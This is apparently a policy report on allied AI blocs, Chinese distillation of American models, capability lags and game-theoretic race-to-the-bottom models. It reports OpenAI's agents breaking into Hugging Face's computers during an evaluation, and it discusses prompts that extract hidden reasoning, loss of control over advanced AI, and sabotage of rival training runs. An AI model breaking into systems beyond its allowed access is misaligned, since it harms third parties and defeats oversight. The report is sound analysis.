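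The open-weight fallback has limits. Moonshot recommends at least 64 chips to serve Kimi K3, about three times as many as it takes to hold the weights in memory. In July, Washington was reportedly considering limits on Chinese open-weight models, so Woodward and Rogoyski advise governments to store the weights themselves rather than count on a download site. They concede that an older model is enough for sorting alerts or reviewing code but may not match an attacker who has the newest one. They think Britain can buy all of these layers except continued access to American frontier models, which it has to secure by diplomacy.

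### European military AI without the United States

In a November 2026 brief, the International Centre for Defence and Security (ICDS) argues that European allies must be able to use military AI without the United States, especially advanced models that coordinate strikes, cyberattacks and other operations on land, at sea and in the air. It cites the fear that the United States could cut off access, as well as Washington's turn away from the allies' common principles for military AI in favor of speed. The ICDS recommends faster deployment and "an entire European AI ecosystem".

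A European army doesn't have to wait for a European ecosystem to deploy AI quickly. It could run a Mistral model or another open-weight model on its own machines now, and France's armed forces ministry announced an agreement with Mistral in January 2026 to use its models on French-controlled infrastructure. For planning and coordination, a somewhat weaker model that the army controls and has trained on its own data may be worth more than a better one that a foreign government can withdraw. The tradeoff is different for finding software flaws, where the best American models are still clearly ahead. An ecosystem that includes European chips would take much longer to build, and Galileo, which took 22 years, is a discouraging precedent.

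### New producers, more users or duplicates?

A national model adds to a country's capabilities only if it is better, for some purpose, than the best model the country could download. The Stimson Center's *We Can't Let the Mythos Moment Consolidate AI Power* (2026) cites an estimate by the researcher Nathan Lambert that open models trail the frontier by six to nine months. A government can run a model at that lag by paying only for the hardware. None of the models in the table is known to beat the leading Chinese open-weight models on every kind of task, and none has made its country a frontier producer.

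So far, these programs have mainly added users who control their own machines. That increases independence, but much of the training work duplicates what is available free, and the national teams duplicate one another's work. The duplication is easier to justify for languages that the big developers neglect, or for military work where a government won't trust a Chinese model. It also trains engineers and provides a fallback if Chinese companies stop releasing their weights.

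Europe had a stronger case for building its own satellite navigation system, Galileo, than it has for building a frontier model today, because it can download existing AI models. The Stimson Center expects the June order to push some countries toward Chinese AI, which they could adopt more quickly than they could build their own.

A second cutoff, or a longer one, could make allies more willing to build their own technology, as the troop withdrawal did for Seoul in 1970. The EU, South Korea and the UAE look best placed to try to build frontier AI, because each has some of the needed money, companies or chips. But they would train it on chips that American companies design and Washington licenses. In that respect they are closer to South Korea in 1975, which needed American financing for its reactors, than to France in 1960.

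## How do frontier capabilities reach countries outside the bloc?

European governments can fall back on Chinese open-weight models because Chinese developers have stayed within months of the American frontier, despite having far less compute. They do their own research, copy published methods, hire experienced people, train on the outputs of American models and, by American accounts, steal. Most of these routes do not go through allied governments.

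### Research, publications and people

DeepSeek has invented methods of its own. One compresses the working memory a model uses while reading a long text. Another makes reinforcement learning, in which a model practices tasks and gets rewards for success, more efficient. A company short of chips has good reason to look for such methods. Epoch AI doubts that they are enough for DeepSeek to catch up, since Google and OpenAI, which had the most compute, made many of the breakthroughs behind current models.

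Copying a breakthrough is faster than making one. In September 2024 OpenAI released o1, the first reasoning model, which works through a problem at length before it answers, and disclosed little about how it was trained. DeepSeek released its own reasoning model, R1, four months later, using perhaps a tenth of the compute by Epoch AI's speculative estimate. A small academic team came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's program for predicting the shapes of proteins, within seven months of its release. Followers gain a lot just from knowing that something can be done. They still have to work out how to do it, though, and MiniMax and Zhipu AI (also known as Z.ai) use much more compute on experiments than on their final training runs.

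Chinese laboratories build openly on each other's work. Lambert (2026), in *Open models in perpetual catch-up*, thinks this could become a large advantage over Silicon Valley, where researchers share secrets informally with friends at other companies.

The movement of researchers mostly favors the United States. Junior researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic earn about twice as much as those at DeepSeek, even after allowing for lower prices in China, and most Chinese AI researchers who go to American institutions stay. A few return with unpublished knowledge, such as which expensive experiments failed. Wu Yonghui, a senior Google researcher, left in 2025 to lead model research at ByteDance. Nobody has a good measure of how much such moves matter. The US government could unintentionally increase them, since its June order barred Anthropic's foreign staff from the company's best models.

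### Open weights

Open weights first spread AI from the United States to China. According to Stanford HAI's *Beyond DeepSeek*, many Chinese laboratories initially built their models on Llama, an open-weight model from the American company Meta. Chinese laboratories now supply models to other countries. *Will the New Export Controls Shake the Foundations* (Graylin and Rosenwasser, 2026) reports that national models in Singapore and the United Arab Emirates build on Alibaba's Qwen.

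They also argue that American restrictions push users toward Chinese models. On OpenRouter, a service that routes requests to many models, Chinese open-weight models went from under 2 percent of traffic in late 2024 to about 61 percent among the top models in 2026. Epoch AI warns that OpenRouter is a misleading sample because most Claude users don't go through it. Graylin and Rosenwasser's other main example is Z.ai's release of GLM-5.2, a leading open-weight model, the day after the June order. Z.ai must have trained the model well before the order, so only the timing and marketing of the release could have been a response to it.

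Open release needs no agreement between governments, and it reaches embargoed countries as easily as friendly ones. But it depends on companies choosing to release their models' weights. Epoch AI noted in April that Alibaba was leaning toward closed models, and Beijing could tell other Chinese companies to do the same.

### Distillation

In a typical case, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1, translated them with a smaller OpenAI model, and assembled 10,750 examples in two languages to train a version of Qwen. AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026), a Reuters report based on more than 300 Chinese documents, uses the project to show how a team can pay for an answer once and reuse it indefinitely.

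Military researchers also do this. A Chinese cyberwarfare unit could not train an outside model on secret code, so it had OpenAI's GPT-3.5 summarize software code and used the summaries to train a domestic model that could run inside military networks. AsiaOne's *Chinese military researchers tap US AI models to train defence systems* (2026) describes this and other cases from more than 80 papers and patents. Some of the cases, such as shrinking an image-processing model to fit on a drone, are ordinary engineering that need not involve an American model.

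On September 8, 2026, the National Security Agency, the FBI and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency accused six Chinese companies of extracting billions of tokens from American models since late 2024. The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* and Caixin Global's *AI distillation in China leaves US tech giants at odds* (2026) report the allegations.

| Company | What the agencies allege |
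|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Organized campaigns since late 2024 against Claude, Gemini, GPT and Grok, partly to make training data for R1 |
| Moonshot AI | Millions of exchanges with Claude and GPT from mid-2025, and use of Fable 5's outputs for Kimi K3 |
| Alibaba | Distillation of Claude and GPT-5 in late 2025 to improve Qwen |
| MiniMax | Extraction of reasoning and reinforcement-learning data |
| StepFun | Extraction of reasoning and coding ability in late 2025 and early 2026 |
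| Z.ai | Billions of tokens from GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus by mid-2026 |

The companies allegedly opened fraudulent accounts, bought access through resellers that strip out customer details, and used a gray market of relay services known as "transfer stations". Some prompts were written to get a model to explain the reasoning, normally hidden by developers, behind an answer it had already given. In February Anthropic had accused DeepSeek, MiniMax and Moonshot of having more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts.

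Distillation traffic is hard to spot. Epoch AI notes that about four billion tokens are enough to distill R1, while NATO alone has used up to 300 billion tokens of OpenAI's models in a month. O'Brien, in *Trump administration vows crackdown on Chinese companies exploiting AI models*, also reports that distillation is difficult to separate from the huge volume of legitimate requests. The three agencies suggested that providers quietly alter their answers to suspected distillers, which would also give worse answers to honest customers suspected by mistake.

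The agencies wrote that the campaigns ran "likely with Chinese government awareness", but did not say that Beijing ordered them. China's Ministry of Commerce had already dismissed the charges against Moonshot in July, saying that they lacked evidence and that many American companies had distilled Chinese models (*Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter's Question*, 2026). Moonshot also denied the charge. Nvidia, Meta, Microsoft and others signed a letter asking Washington not to confuse a standard technique with unauthorized access. These companies sell chips, sell cloud services or release open models, so they would lose from broad restrictions. The law does little to settle the dispute because neither country clearly defines distillation, according to a Chinese intellectual-property specialist who spoke to Caixin Global.

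### Theft

The best-documented theft involved secrets about Google's chips and the software that runs its AI data centers. In 2024 the Justice Department indicted a former Google engineer for stealing these secrets and sharing them with two Chinese companies, according to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026). A jury convicted the engineer in January 2026.

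There is no public evidence that a foreign state has stolen the weights of a leading closed model. This is only weak reassurance, since a careful thief would copy the weights and not disclose the theft. The known leaks came from people who had legitimate copies. In 2023 Meta gave approved researchers the weights of the first Llama model, and someone posted them online within about a week. In 2024 an employee of an early customer of the French developer Mistral leaked one of Mistral's models.

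### How far behind are the followers?

Epoch AI combines results from many benchmarks into one score, the Epoch Capabilities Index, on which OpenAI's GPT-5 scores 150. It then estimates how long open-weight models take to match the scores of the best closed models. For example, Moonshot's open-weight Kimi K2.6, released on April 20, 2026, scores 151.6. Google's closed Gemini 3 Pro had scored 153.5 in November 2025, so Kimi K2.6 was about five months behind. Epoch AI estimates that the average lag since January 2026 was four months.

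An estimate of how far one model lags the frontier is very uncertain. Epoch AI's margin of error for Kimi K2.6's score runs from 148 to 159, a range that includes the scores of nearly every frontier model from GPT-5 in August 2025 to GPT-5.5 in April 2026. The average lag over many models is more reliable.

| Comparison | Published | Lag in months |
|---|---|---|
| Open and closed models overall (Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*) | October 2025 | About 3 |
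| Open and closed models overall (Epoch AI) | May 2026 | 4 |
| Open and closed models on furniture assembly, a test of visual reasoning (Epoch AI) | September 2026 | About 7 |
| Open and closed models on cyber skills (Epoch AI) | October 2026 | 6 to 7 |

Open models lag further behind closed ones on private benchmarks, whose questions developers can't see. Across 17 benchmarks in spring 2026, open models passed a given score four to six months after closed models first did on public tests, and eight to ten months after on private ones. Developers of open models probably train more heavily on tasks that resemble the public tests. But evaluators often run open models through outside hosting companies to keep private questions secret, and a badly configured host can make a model look worse than it is.

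Britain's AI Security Institute found a shorter lag in hacking. Its July 2026 report, *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, reported that leading open models trailed by four to seven months, down from six to ten through most of 2025. The institute warned that open models might take longer to match the large jumps that Anthropic's Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 made in April. Such estimates cover only capability levels that trailing models have already reached, so they can miss a gap that is still growing.

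Comparing countries gives a slightly different result from comparing open and closed models, because some Chinese models are closed and some American ones are open. Epoch AI estimated in January 2026 that Chinese models had trailed American ones by seven months on average since 2023. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) put DeepSeek V4 Pro about eight months behind, according to Digital Watch's *DeepSeek V4 trails US frontier by eight months, according to CAISI evaluation*. British testers found the same model five months behind on short hacking tasks but weaker than a seven-month-old American model on a simulated network. The overall gap is probably four to eight months, and the shorter estimates come from well-known public tests.

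A lag of a given number of months also means more than it used to. In *On Kimi K3*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz guessed that Kimi K3 was about six months behind and wrote that "the months are denser now".

### What Kimi K3 could break into

*UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) is the most detailed test of a follower. It used ExploitBench, a set of 41 real flaws in the part of the Chrome browser that runs web-page code. A model gets a known flaw and tries to turn it into a working attack, with credit for each stage it reaches. Kimi K3 scored 32 percent, against 24 percent for GLM-5.2. Kimi K3 never reached the last stage, which is running its own code on the target, while the leading American models reached it on an average of 20 of the 41 tasks.

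The second test was a 32-step attack on a simulated company network, which would take a human expert about 20 hours. Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average and finished the attack in one of ten attempts, while the two strongest American models finished it in six and seven of ten.

With only ten attempts, a model that succeeds once could have a true success rate anywhere from below 1 percent to about 45 percent, and one that succeeds six times could have a rate from 26 to 88 percent. The ExploitBench result is firmer, because a model that could complete even a tenth of the tasks would be very unlikely to score zero out of 41. But Kimi K3's overall cyber rating is based on that benchmark alone. The simulated network also had no defenders, and its builders had deliberately left a way through it.

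The testers switched off the American models' safeguards to measure their full ability, while Kimi K3's safeguards didn't stop it from attempting attacks. This is the right comparison for a foreign government that wants to know who leads. The American advantage would be much smaller for a criminal choosing between the public versions, because the American ones refuse many requests for help with attacks.

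The gap in practical attacks soon narrowed. In October, Epoch AI reported that Z.ai's GLM-5.3 had used published Firefox fixes to build working attacks on six releases, for roughly $1,000 each, before users received the updates.

### How much does distillation explain?

An American official told Reuters that Washington considers industrial-scale distillation the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap. Two people familiar with Chinese developers' work told Reuters that distillation was one of several factors, along with engineering, algorithms, data and model design, as AsiaOne reports.

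If the compute needed to match a model halves every eight months and China's stock of chips doubles every year, then by rough arithmetic the sevenfold compute gap with the US should by itself put Chinese developers about thirteen months behind. They are four to eight months behind, so something saves them at least five months. The true saving may be smaller, because American companies probably use more of their compute to serve customers. If distillation cut the compute needed to a third, it would save seven or eight months by the same arithmetic, enough to explain the whole difference.

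Other evidence suggests that distillation explains less than that. Kimi K3, for example, was accused of copying Fable 5. The public could use Fable 5 for three days in June and again from July 1, and Moonshot announced Kimi K3 on July 16. Nobody pre-trains a model with 2.8 trillion weights in under three weeks, so Fable 5's outputs could only have refined a model that Moonshot already had. Outputs from older American models could have helped earlier in its development. Lambert adds that distillation matters less as developers rely more on reinforcement learning, where a model learns from its own attempts.

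Kimi K3's weakness in hacking suggests the opposite. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* proposes distillation as a possible explanation for the weakness. Filters on the public American models block many hacking requests, so anyone distilling from them would collect few good examples. If that explanation is right, Chinese models should trail most in whatever American developers withhold. The six-to-seven-month lag in cyber skills fits that prediction, but the lag on furniture assembly is just as long, and nobody restricts that skill.

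Losing all access to the outputs of American models would add perhaps two to five months to China's lag. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, argued in April that distilled abilities may not last as detection improves. American developers can also withhold their best models from the general public, as Anthropic did with Mythos.

### China as a supplier

China offers its partners much of what the American bloc offers, with fewer conditions on use. In July 2026 President Xi Jinping said in Shanghai that AI should not be "a solo performance by a single country". He offered to work with African, Latin American and Southeast Asian countries through a new body, the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization, according to Chatham House's *What the UK should learn from Kimi K3* (2026). Alibaba and Huawei already run cloud data centers in several of these regions. In 2024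 Beijing promised ten AI training courses and seminars for developing countries by the end of 2025.

A partner that rents from Huawei's cloud depends on a foreign host just as one that rents from Microsoft does. Chinese open-weight models give a partner more independence. However, China's own developers are short of chips, which limits its ability to supply partners with anything larger.

Public evidence of military AI cooperation between China and Russia is thin. Officials from the two countries met in Beijing in February 2024 to compare their policies on military AI, and President Vladimir Putin later told his government and Sberbank, a state-controlled bank that develops AI, to expand joint research with China. In 2025 Ukrainian military intelligence described a Russian drone, the V2U, that could search for targets on its own. It carried a Chinese-made minicomputer with an Nvidia processor.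 The drone is evidence that Russia uses Chinese parts, which it buys on a large scale, but not that the two militaries are developing AI together.

There is no public evidence that Beijing has given Russia the weights of a closed model or taught it to train one. Russia has less need for such help because it can download China's best open models. Yandex, Russia's largest internet company, said in 2025 that it had used the weights of Qwen, a Chinese open model, as the starting point for training one of its main models. Russia can therefore use and adapt AI close to the Chinese frontier without a military agreement, but it still lacks the chips to build its own frontier model.

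### Do more allies mean more leaks?

The biggest known leaks in AI had little to do with military alliances. The six Chinese companies allegedly used fake accounts, resellers and relay services, which would work equally well if no allied government had access. The Google engineer worked for an American company. Llama's weights leaked after Meta shared them with researchers, and open-weight models are public by design. Cutting off every allied agency's access to American models would therefore do very little to slow distillation. CyberScoop's *Feds accuse China of ‘systematic’ distillation of U.S. AI models* reports that the September advisory called for sharing information with allied nations to stop it.

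Each additional partner matters more when only selected partners can use a model. In April 2026 Anthropic began investigating claims that unauthorized users had gained access to Mythos, according to the magazine Security Management. An outsider who steals access to a hosted model can collect answers until the developer notices and closes the account. Two hundred careful partners may be safer than fifty careless ones, since a developer can monitor activity on each account.

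Sharing weights would be much riskier, because a theft can't be undone. Suppose each organization holding a copy has a 1 percent chance of having it stolen in a given year. With one holder, the yearly risk of a leak is 1 percent, but with one in each of the 32 NATO countries it is about 28 percent. The real chances are unknown and would vary among allies, but Fuchs passed bomb secrets to Moscow from within a far smaller group.

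## Does forming a bloc make the AI race more dangerous?

Keeping model weights at home and chips away from a rival should leave a bloc further ahead. Many supporters of blocs think this lead is good for safety because it gives developers time to test their models properly. But the same measures can frighten the rival into taking more risks. Economists and political scientists have built simple mathematical models of such races to help work out when each effect is stronger.

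### Two teams that know each other's strength

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models several teams competing to build the first transformative AI. Each team has a capability, c, and chooses a safety level, s, between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (full precautions). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's safety level is the chance that its AI works as intended, so if the winner chose 0.4, the chance of a disaster is 60 percent. A disaster is equally bad for everyone.

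Each team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. If a rival succeeds, the team gets 1 − e, where e (enmity) is the share of the value it loses when the rival wins. At e = 0 a team doesn't care who wins, and at e = 1 a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

Suppose there are two teams, each knows the other's capability, and the leader is ahead by D. The follower can still win by taking fewer precautions, but its safety level has to be lower than the leader's by more than D. If the leader's safety level is s, the follower has two options:

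- It can stay behind. The leader's AI then works with probability s, which is worth s(1 − e) to the follower.
- It can overtake by choosing a safety level just under s − D. Its own AI then works with that probability, which is worth about s − D.

The follower gains by overtaking if s − D is greater than s(1 − e), which simplifies to s greater than D/e. The leader therefore chooses a safety level of D/e. If it took more precautions, the follower would overtake, and if it took fewer, it would add risk without improving its chance of winning. Once the lead, D, is as large as the enmity, e, the leader can take full precautions.

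The paper's formula calculates the leader's safety level by dividing its lead over the second-place team by the enmity. With a lead of 0.2 and enmity of 0.5, the safety level is 0.4. An alliance that doubles the lead to 0.4 raises safety to 0.8. An alliance that leaves the lead unchanged but raises enmity to 1 lowers safety to 0.2. An alliance that doubles both leaves safety at 0.4.

In this model, a bloc makes the race safer only if it increases the lead by a larger factor than it increases enmity. Only the follower's enmity counts, because the calculation depends on whether the follower chooses to overtake. For AI, Beijing's expectations of life after an American victory therefore matter more than Washington's opinion of Beijing.

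In the model, a lead of 0.2 means that the follower has to give up 0.2 more safety than the leader to draw level. Nobody knows how to convert China's lag of four to eight months into that unit, so the formula can suggest whether a policy raises or lowers the risk but not how large the risk is.

### More teams and better information

Armstrong and colleagues also calculated the average risk when each team's capability is random. If capabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1, enmity is 0.5 and everyone knows everyone's capability, their formula gives a 42 percent chance of disaster with two teams and 67 percent with five. The risk rises because more teams usually mean a smaller gap between the best two. They therefore recommend encouraging teams to merge. They found one exception, when teams know only their own capability and capability matters much more than cutting corners. In that case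 only weak teams take risks, and a weak team rarely beats many others.

Military blocs have not merged the main competitors, and OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and others still race one another inside the American bloc. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) cites a finding by Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues that splitting an industry among more firms shifts its resources toward speed.

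The 2013 paper's most surprising result is that risk is lowest when no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. When enmity is at its maximum, risk is generally higher if teams know each other's capabilities than if each knows only its own, because teams that know the race is close are tempted to cut corners. By that logic, the British and American testers may have done some harm by publishing how far Kimi K3 trailed the best American models.

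Newer models give a reason to doubt this. In the 2013 model each team chooses its safety level once, while in *Racing to Ruin* (2026) firms can respond to each other over time. When the risk of disaster is high compared with profits, each firm wants to stop if and only if its rivals stop, so it needs to see what they are doing. If monitoring is poor, the race becomes a war of attrition, in which each firm keeps going, hoping the others will stop first. Real developers constantly watch and respond to each other, so the newer result is probably the better guide.

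### When luck helps to decide the winner

In *Racing to the Precipice* the highest score always wins. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, let the weaker side win sometimes. They call a race decisive if a small advantage makes victory much more likely, and measure decisiveness by a number, m. The D/e formula is the special case in which m is infinite. At m = 5, a side that is ahead by 0.2 and takes the same precautions as its rival wins about 73 percent of the time.

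Solving their equations for the earlier example gives the chances of disaster in the last column.

| What the bloc does | Lead | Enmity | Disaster risk, best score always wins | Disaster risk, m = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.2 | 0.5 | 60% | 15% |
| Doubles the lead | 0.4 | 0.5 | 20% | 6% |
| Doubles enmity | 0.2 | 1 | 80% | 58% |
| Doubles both | 0.4 | 1 | 60% | 52% |

Luck makes both sides more careful, because cutting corners only slightly improves their chance of winning. It also changes how forming a bloc affects the risk. Doubling both the lead and the enmity leaves the risk unchanged when the best score always wins, but more than triples it when luck matters, because a longer lead can remove only a danger that was already small, while greater enmity creates a new one.

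Emery-Xu and colleagues think that races become more decisive as the remaining steps become clearer. In 1939 and 1940, estimates of the uranium-235 needed for a bomb ranged from one pound to 44 tons, and physicists were still publishing key results. By 1942 the Americans could forecast fairly well how long the work would take, and were spending heavily and keeping the results secret. Frontier AI looks closer to 1942 than to 1940, because developers know that more compute and better training methods will bring improvement. But companies a few months apart can still overtake each other with one good idea, so treating the race as infinitely decisive is too extreme.

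They also find that a state that is less concerned about a disaster takes more risks, and that a democracy racing against such a state cuts more corners than it would against another democracy. The race is also more dangerous in their analysis if the loser's tests can cause a disaster too. This seems true of AI, since an accident in a trailing laboratory could harm everyone. A bloc that withheld safety methods as well as chips from its rival might therefore increase its own risk.

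### A rival close enough to gamble

*Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) concludes that a longer lead does not always make the race safer, contrary to what the D/e formula implies. In its model, each state chooses between using a risky technology now and waiting until it understands the technology better.

Evenly matched rivals can both wait, because each still has a good chance of winning with a safer version. A state that is hopelessly behind gains nothing by rushing. The danger comes from a state that is too far behind to win by waiting but close enough to win by taking risks. If that state is also very hostile to the leader, it cuts corners on safety, and the shared risk falls if it catches up. If the lagging state is only moderately hostile, or is weaker, catching up makes the race more dangerous.

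China in 2026 looks like the state that gambles in *Safety Not Guaranteed*. It trails the United States by months, has far less compute, and is the main target of American controls. A somewhat longer American lead might leave it in the same position. A lead long enough to make Beijing give up would be safer in this model, but four years of chip controls have instead made China invest more in its own industry. The comparison is loose, however, because the paper describes a contest for one decisive advantage. AI companies release a series of models, and a reckless release by a Chinese company would not end the race.

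*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) offers some experimental support for the idea that followers take more risks. But people playing a laboratory game have far less to lose than a government, so the experiment is better evidence of how people react to losing than of what Beijing would do.

*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) models two firms that choose at every moment how fast to develop AI, while safety research advances at its own speed. In one possible outcome, the firm that is behind always races, while the leader runs a certain distance ahead of what safety research can handle and then pauses until either safety research or the rival catches up. The lead makes the leader more cautious, but only late and only while the lead lasts. Another possible outcome is that both firms race, and faster safety research does not rule this out,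 even when it is almost as fast as development.

### What leaders have done with their leads

The US did not slow down when it led earlier arms races. Emery-Xu and colleagues cite the former Pentagon analyst Daniel Ellsberg's account that the Manhattan Project kept taking unnecessary risks after it was clear that Germany would lose the war. In 1961 American officials learned that the Soviet Union had four intercontinental missiles, not the hundreds they had feared. The US already had 40, and by 1965 it had more than 1,000. These cases suggest that officials who have a lead usually want to extend it, though building more missiles is not the same as skipping safety tests.

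AI developers showed more restraint in 2026. On November 30, Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve the model's alignment (how well it behaves as its developers intend) and the security of its weights. The company also moved more than 100 technical employees to safety-related work (Rojas, 2026, *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January*). Amodei said no incident had prompted the delay.

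StanislavKrym's *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026) quotes Amodei calling six weeks "very substantial" because American companies are rarely more than a few months apart and rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. By his figures, Anthropic gave up between a ninth and a quarter of the lead over China. By the four-to-eight-month estimates, it gave up between a sixth and a third.

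The effect on the whole field is probably much smaller. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimated that the delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days. The exact number deserves little weight because it comes from a model, but there are good reasons to expect a small effect, since Anthropic's smaller experiments and every other developer's work continue.

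OpenAI also held back twice. In July, its agents broke into the computers of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a security evaluation. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the breach had forced the company to pause its training, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). In September, Reuters reported that OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, a model planned for October, after it fell short in alignment tests. OpenAI released a later model, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November, so its customers waited about a month longer than planned.

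These decisions are weak evidence that having a lead encourages caution, because neither company was far ahead of its American competitors. Other causes explain the decisions at least as well. OpenAI's July pause followed an accident, and the September decision followed bad test results. Staff were also pushing for restraint. In July, 1,386 employees of frontier AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which asks the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for slowing AI development. It describes each company and country as being under intense pressure not to slow down alone.

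A bloc's lead over its rival does little for safety if the developers inside the bloc are racing each other. Anthropic could be a year ahead of every Chinese company and still feel unable to pause for long if OpenAI were a month behind. Chip controls have probably added three to eight months to the American lead over China, while the delays companies have announced for safety add up to weeks. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, told Fortune in September that the industry needed "predictable, verifiable pacing across the frontier" rather than decisions by single companies.

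The models and the 2026 record suggest that the American bloc has not yet made the race safer. The bloc has lengthened its lead but has not used it much for safety, and it has given China more reason to fear losing. It may have made the race somewhat more dangerous, but no one has measured how much Beijing's fears have grown, or how much they would have grown without the controls.

### A coalition of democracies that stays ahead

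In an October 2024 essay, *Machines of Loving Grace*, Amodei proposed that a coalition of democracies gain a clear advantage in powerful AI. It would secure its supply chain, develop AI quickly and keep chips and chipmaking equipment from its adversaries. It would then use AI to achieve military superiority while offering a share of the benefits to countries that supported it. Amodei hoped that even the coalition's worst adversaries would eventually be better off accepting the offer than competing.

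The plan can lower or raise enmity (e), because a rival has less to lose if it expects a share of the benefits and more to lose if it expects military domination. The effect depends largely on whether the rival believes the offer. *The IAEA Solution* (Stafford and Trager, 2022) models a related bargain in which the leader shares other discoveries and the laggard gives up one dangerous technology. In the model, the two sides can sometimes keep such a pact without outside enforcement, but when the prize is large, this depends on the size of the gap between them.

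Amodei has since put more weight on slowing down, arguing in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026) that developers must improve their models more slowly so that work on preventing harm can keep up. But the essay's second part, published in November, still calls stopping or pausing infeasible and undesirable, partly because "we must not allow authoritarian states to build AI first." These positions are compatible if the lead over authoritarian states is long enough for the needed safety work.

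The AI Futures Project thinks a bloc's lead is far too short. Lifland (2026) estimates in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* that reducing the risk to a very low level would take many years of slower development. The group would pause AI research as soon as possible and try hard to negotiate an international slowdown. If China refused, it would resume development as slowly as it could without losing. The main disagreement is over how long it would take to make very advanced AI safe. A bloc's lead might just cover six months of work, but no export control could create a ten-year lead.

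In *The Hopium Wars*, a reply to Amodei's 2024 essay, the physicist Max Tegmark rejected the strategy altogether. He argued that developers are much closer to building AI that outperforms humans than to knowing how to control it, so whichever side won the race would lose control of its own AI. He proposed instead that each country set binding safety standards out of self-interest and keep developing AI tools that people can control.

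This objection applies to the racing models as well. Armstrong and colleagues assume that a team can always achieve full safety (s = 1) by accepting a lower score. If nobody knows how to make the most advanced AI safe, even a team with an enormous lead cannot build it with full safety. A self-interested state would then do best to stop. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) similarly argues that self-interest could lead two countries to a moratorium on superintelligence. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) doubts that officials would see it that way, and warns that they might tolerate a double-digit chance of losing control if the alternative seemed to be falling behind.

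Tegmark's conclusion depends on a claim that nobody can yet test. Current alignment methods work imperfectly on current models, and it is unclear whether they will work better or worse as models improve. But the objection doesn't require certainty, because relying only on a lead of a few months is reckless if there is even a one-in-three chance that the lead is too short.

The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control* criticizes the coalition strategy on different grounds. It notes that Amodei warned in 2017 that a US-China race could create "the perfect storm for safety catastrophes to happen." It also argues that if leaders believe the first country to reach human-level AI will dominate the other, each will consider attacking before the other gets there. It identifies Taiwan as a particular danger because of its chip factories. China has not attacked Taiwan since the essay was published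 in 2025, but the incentive the essay describes would get stronger as AI improved.

### One allied project

A coalition could also replace the competing companies with a single project. Belfield proposes a partnership between the US government, its allies and the leading Western companies, with tiers of partners modeled on the F-35 program. The project would run a pilot, build larger clusters if the pilot went well, gradually absorb the remaining private projects, and finally seek agreements with adversaries. The clusters would be in the United States, under American security. Partners could use the models through hosted access, or licensed bodies in each country could hold the weights.

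Belfield compares an allied project with a private race and a purely American project on seven criteria. The allied project ranks best on five, including safety and the risk of conflict, second on security and last on feasibility. Belfield expects a clear lead to remove the pressure to rush. Belfield also thinks including allies would make the project less threatening, because an American president could not easily prepare a surprise attack in secret if several governments and companies had to take part.

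This proposal addresses the race among American companies and could also lengthen the lead over China. If three equally matched developers pooled their chips, the project would have three times the compute of each. By the same rough arithmetic as for China's compute gap, that is worth seven or eight months, about as much as the current lead. Most of that gain would come from merging American companies. The allies would mainly contribute money, energy, engineers and their firms' place in the chip supply chain.

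The main danger is enmity. Beijing might see a single project backed by a dozen governments as a new Manhattan Project, whatever the allies said about sharing the benefits. Belfield expects Washington to make the final decisions, so the allies' involvement might not reassure Beijing much. In the worked example, a project that doubled both the lead and enmity would bring no safety benefit, and would make the race more dangerous if luck played a part.

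Developers with separate shareholders and rival products also have little reason to merge. Belfield's case assumes that progress will keep depending mainly on larger training runs, and Belfield concedes that better algorithms would weaken the argument. The modest compute behind most of Anthropic's 2026 models suggests that this has begun. If progress depends less on compute, a secret rival project would be easier to run, and governments would find it harder to merge every project into one.

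### Deterrence by sabotage

In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt, and entrepreneur Alexandr Wang expect rivals to limit the race by threatening each other's projects. They call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (Fujimoto and Benz, 2026) compares it to nuclear deterrence and defines it as rivals answering any state's aggressive bid for sole dominance in AI with preventive sabotage. Hackers might corrupt a training run, or in the extreme case a state might bomb a data center.

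On this view, a long lead invites an attack instead of giving the leader more time. A bloc would also spread the danger among its members. If an allied project put a cluster in Norway, a strike on it would be an attack on a NATO member. That might deter the attacker, or it might draw all 32 NATO countries into a war.

The threat works only if each side can see what the other is building and can damage it. Large data centers are visible from space, but a state would struggle to tell an ordinary training run from a bid for dominance. Smaller training runs would make this even harder. Bombing a data center also does not destroy a finished model if copies of its weights exist elsewhere.

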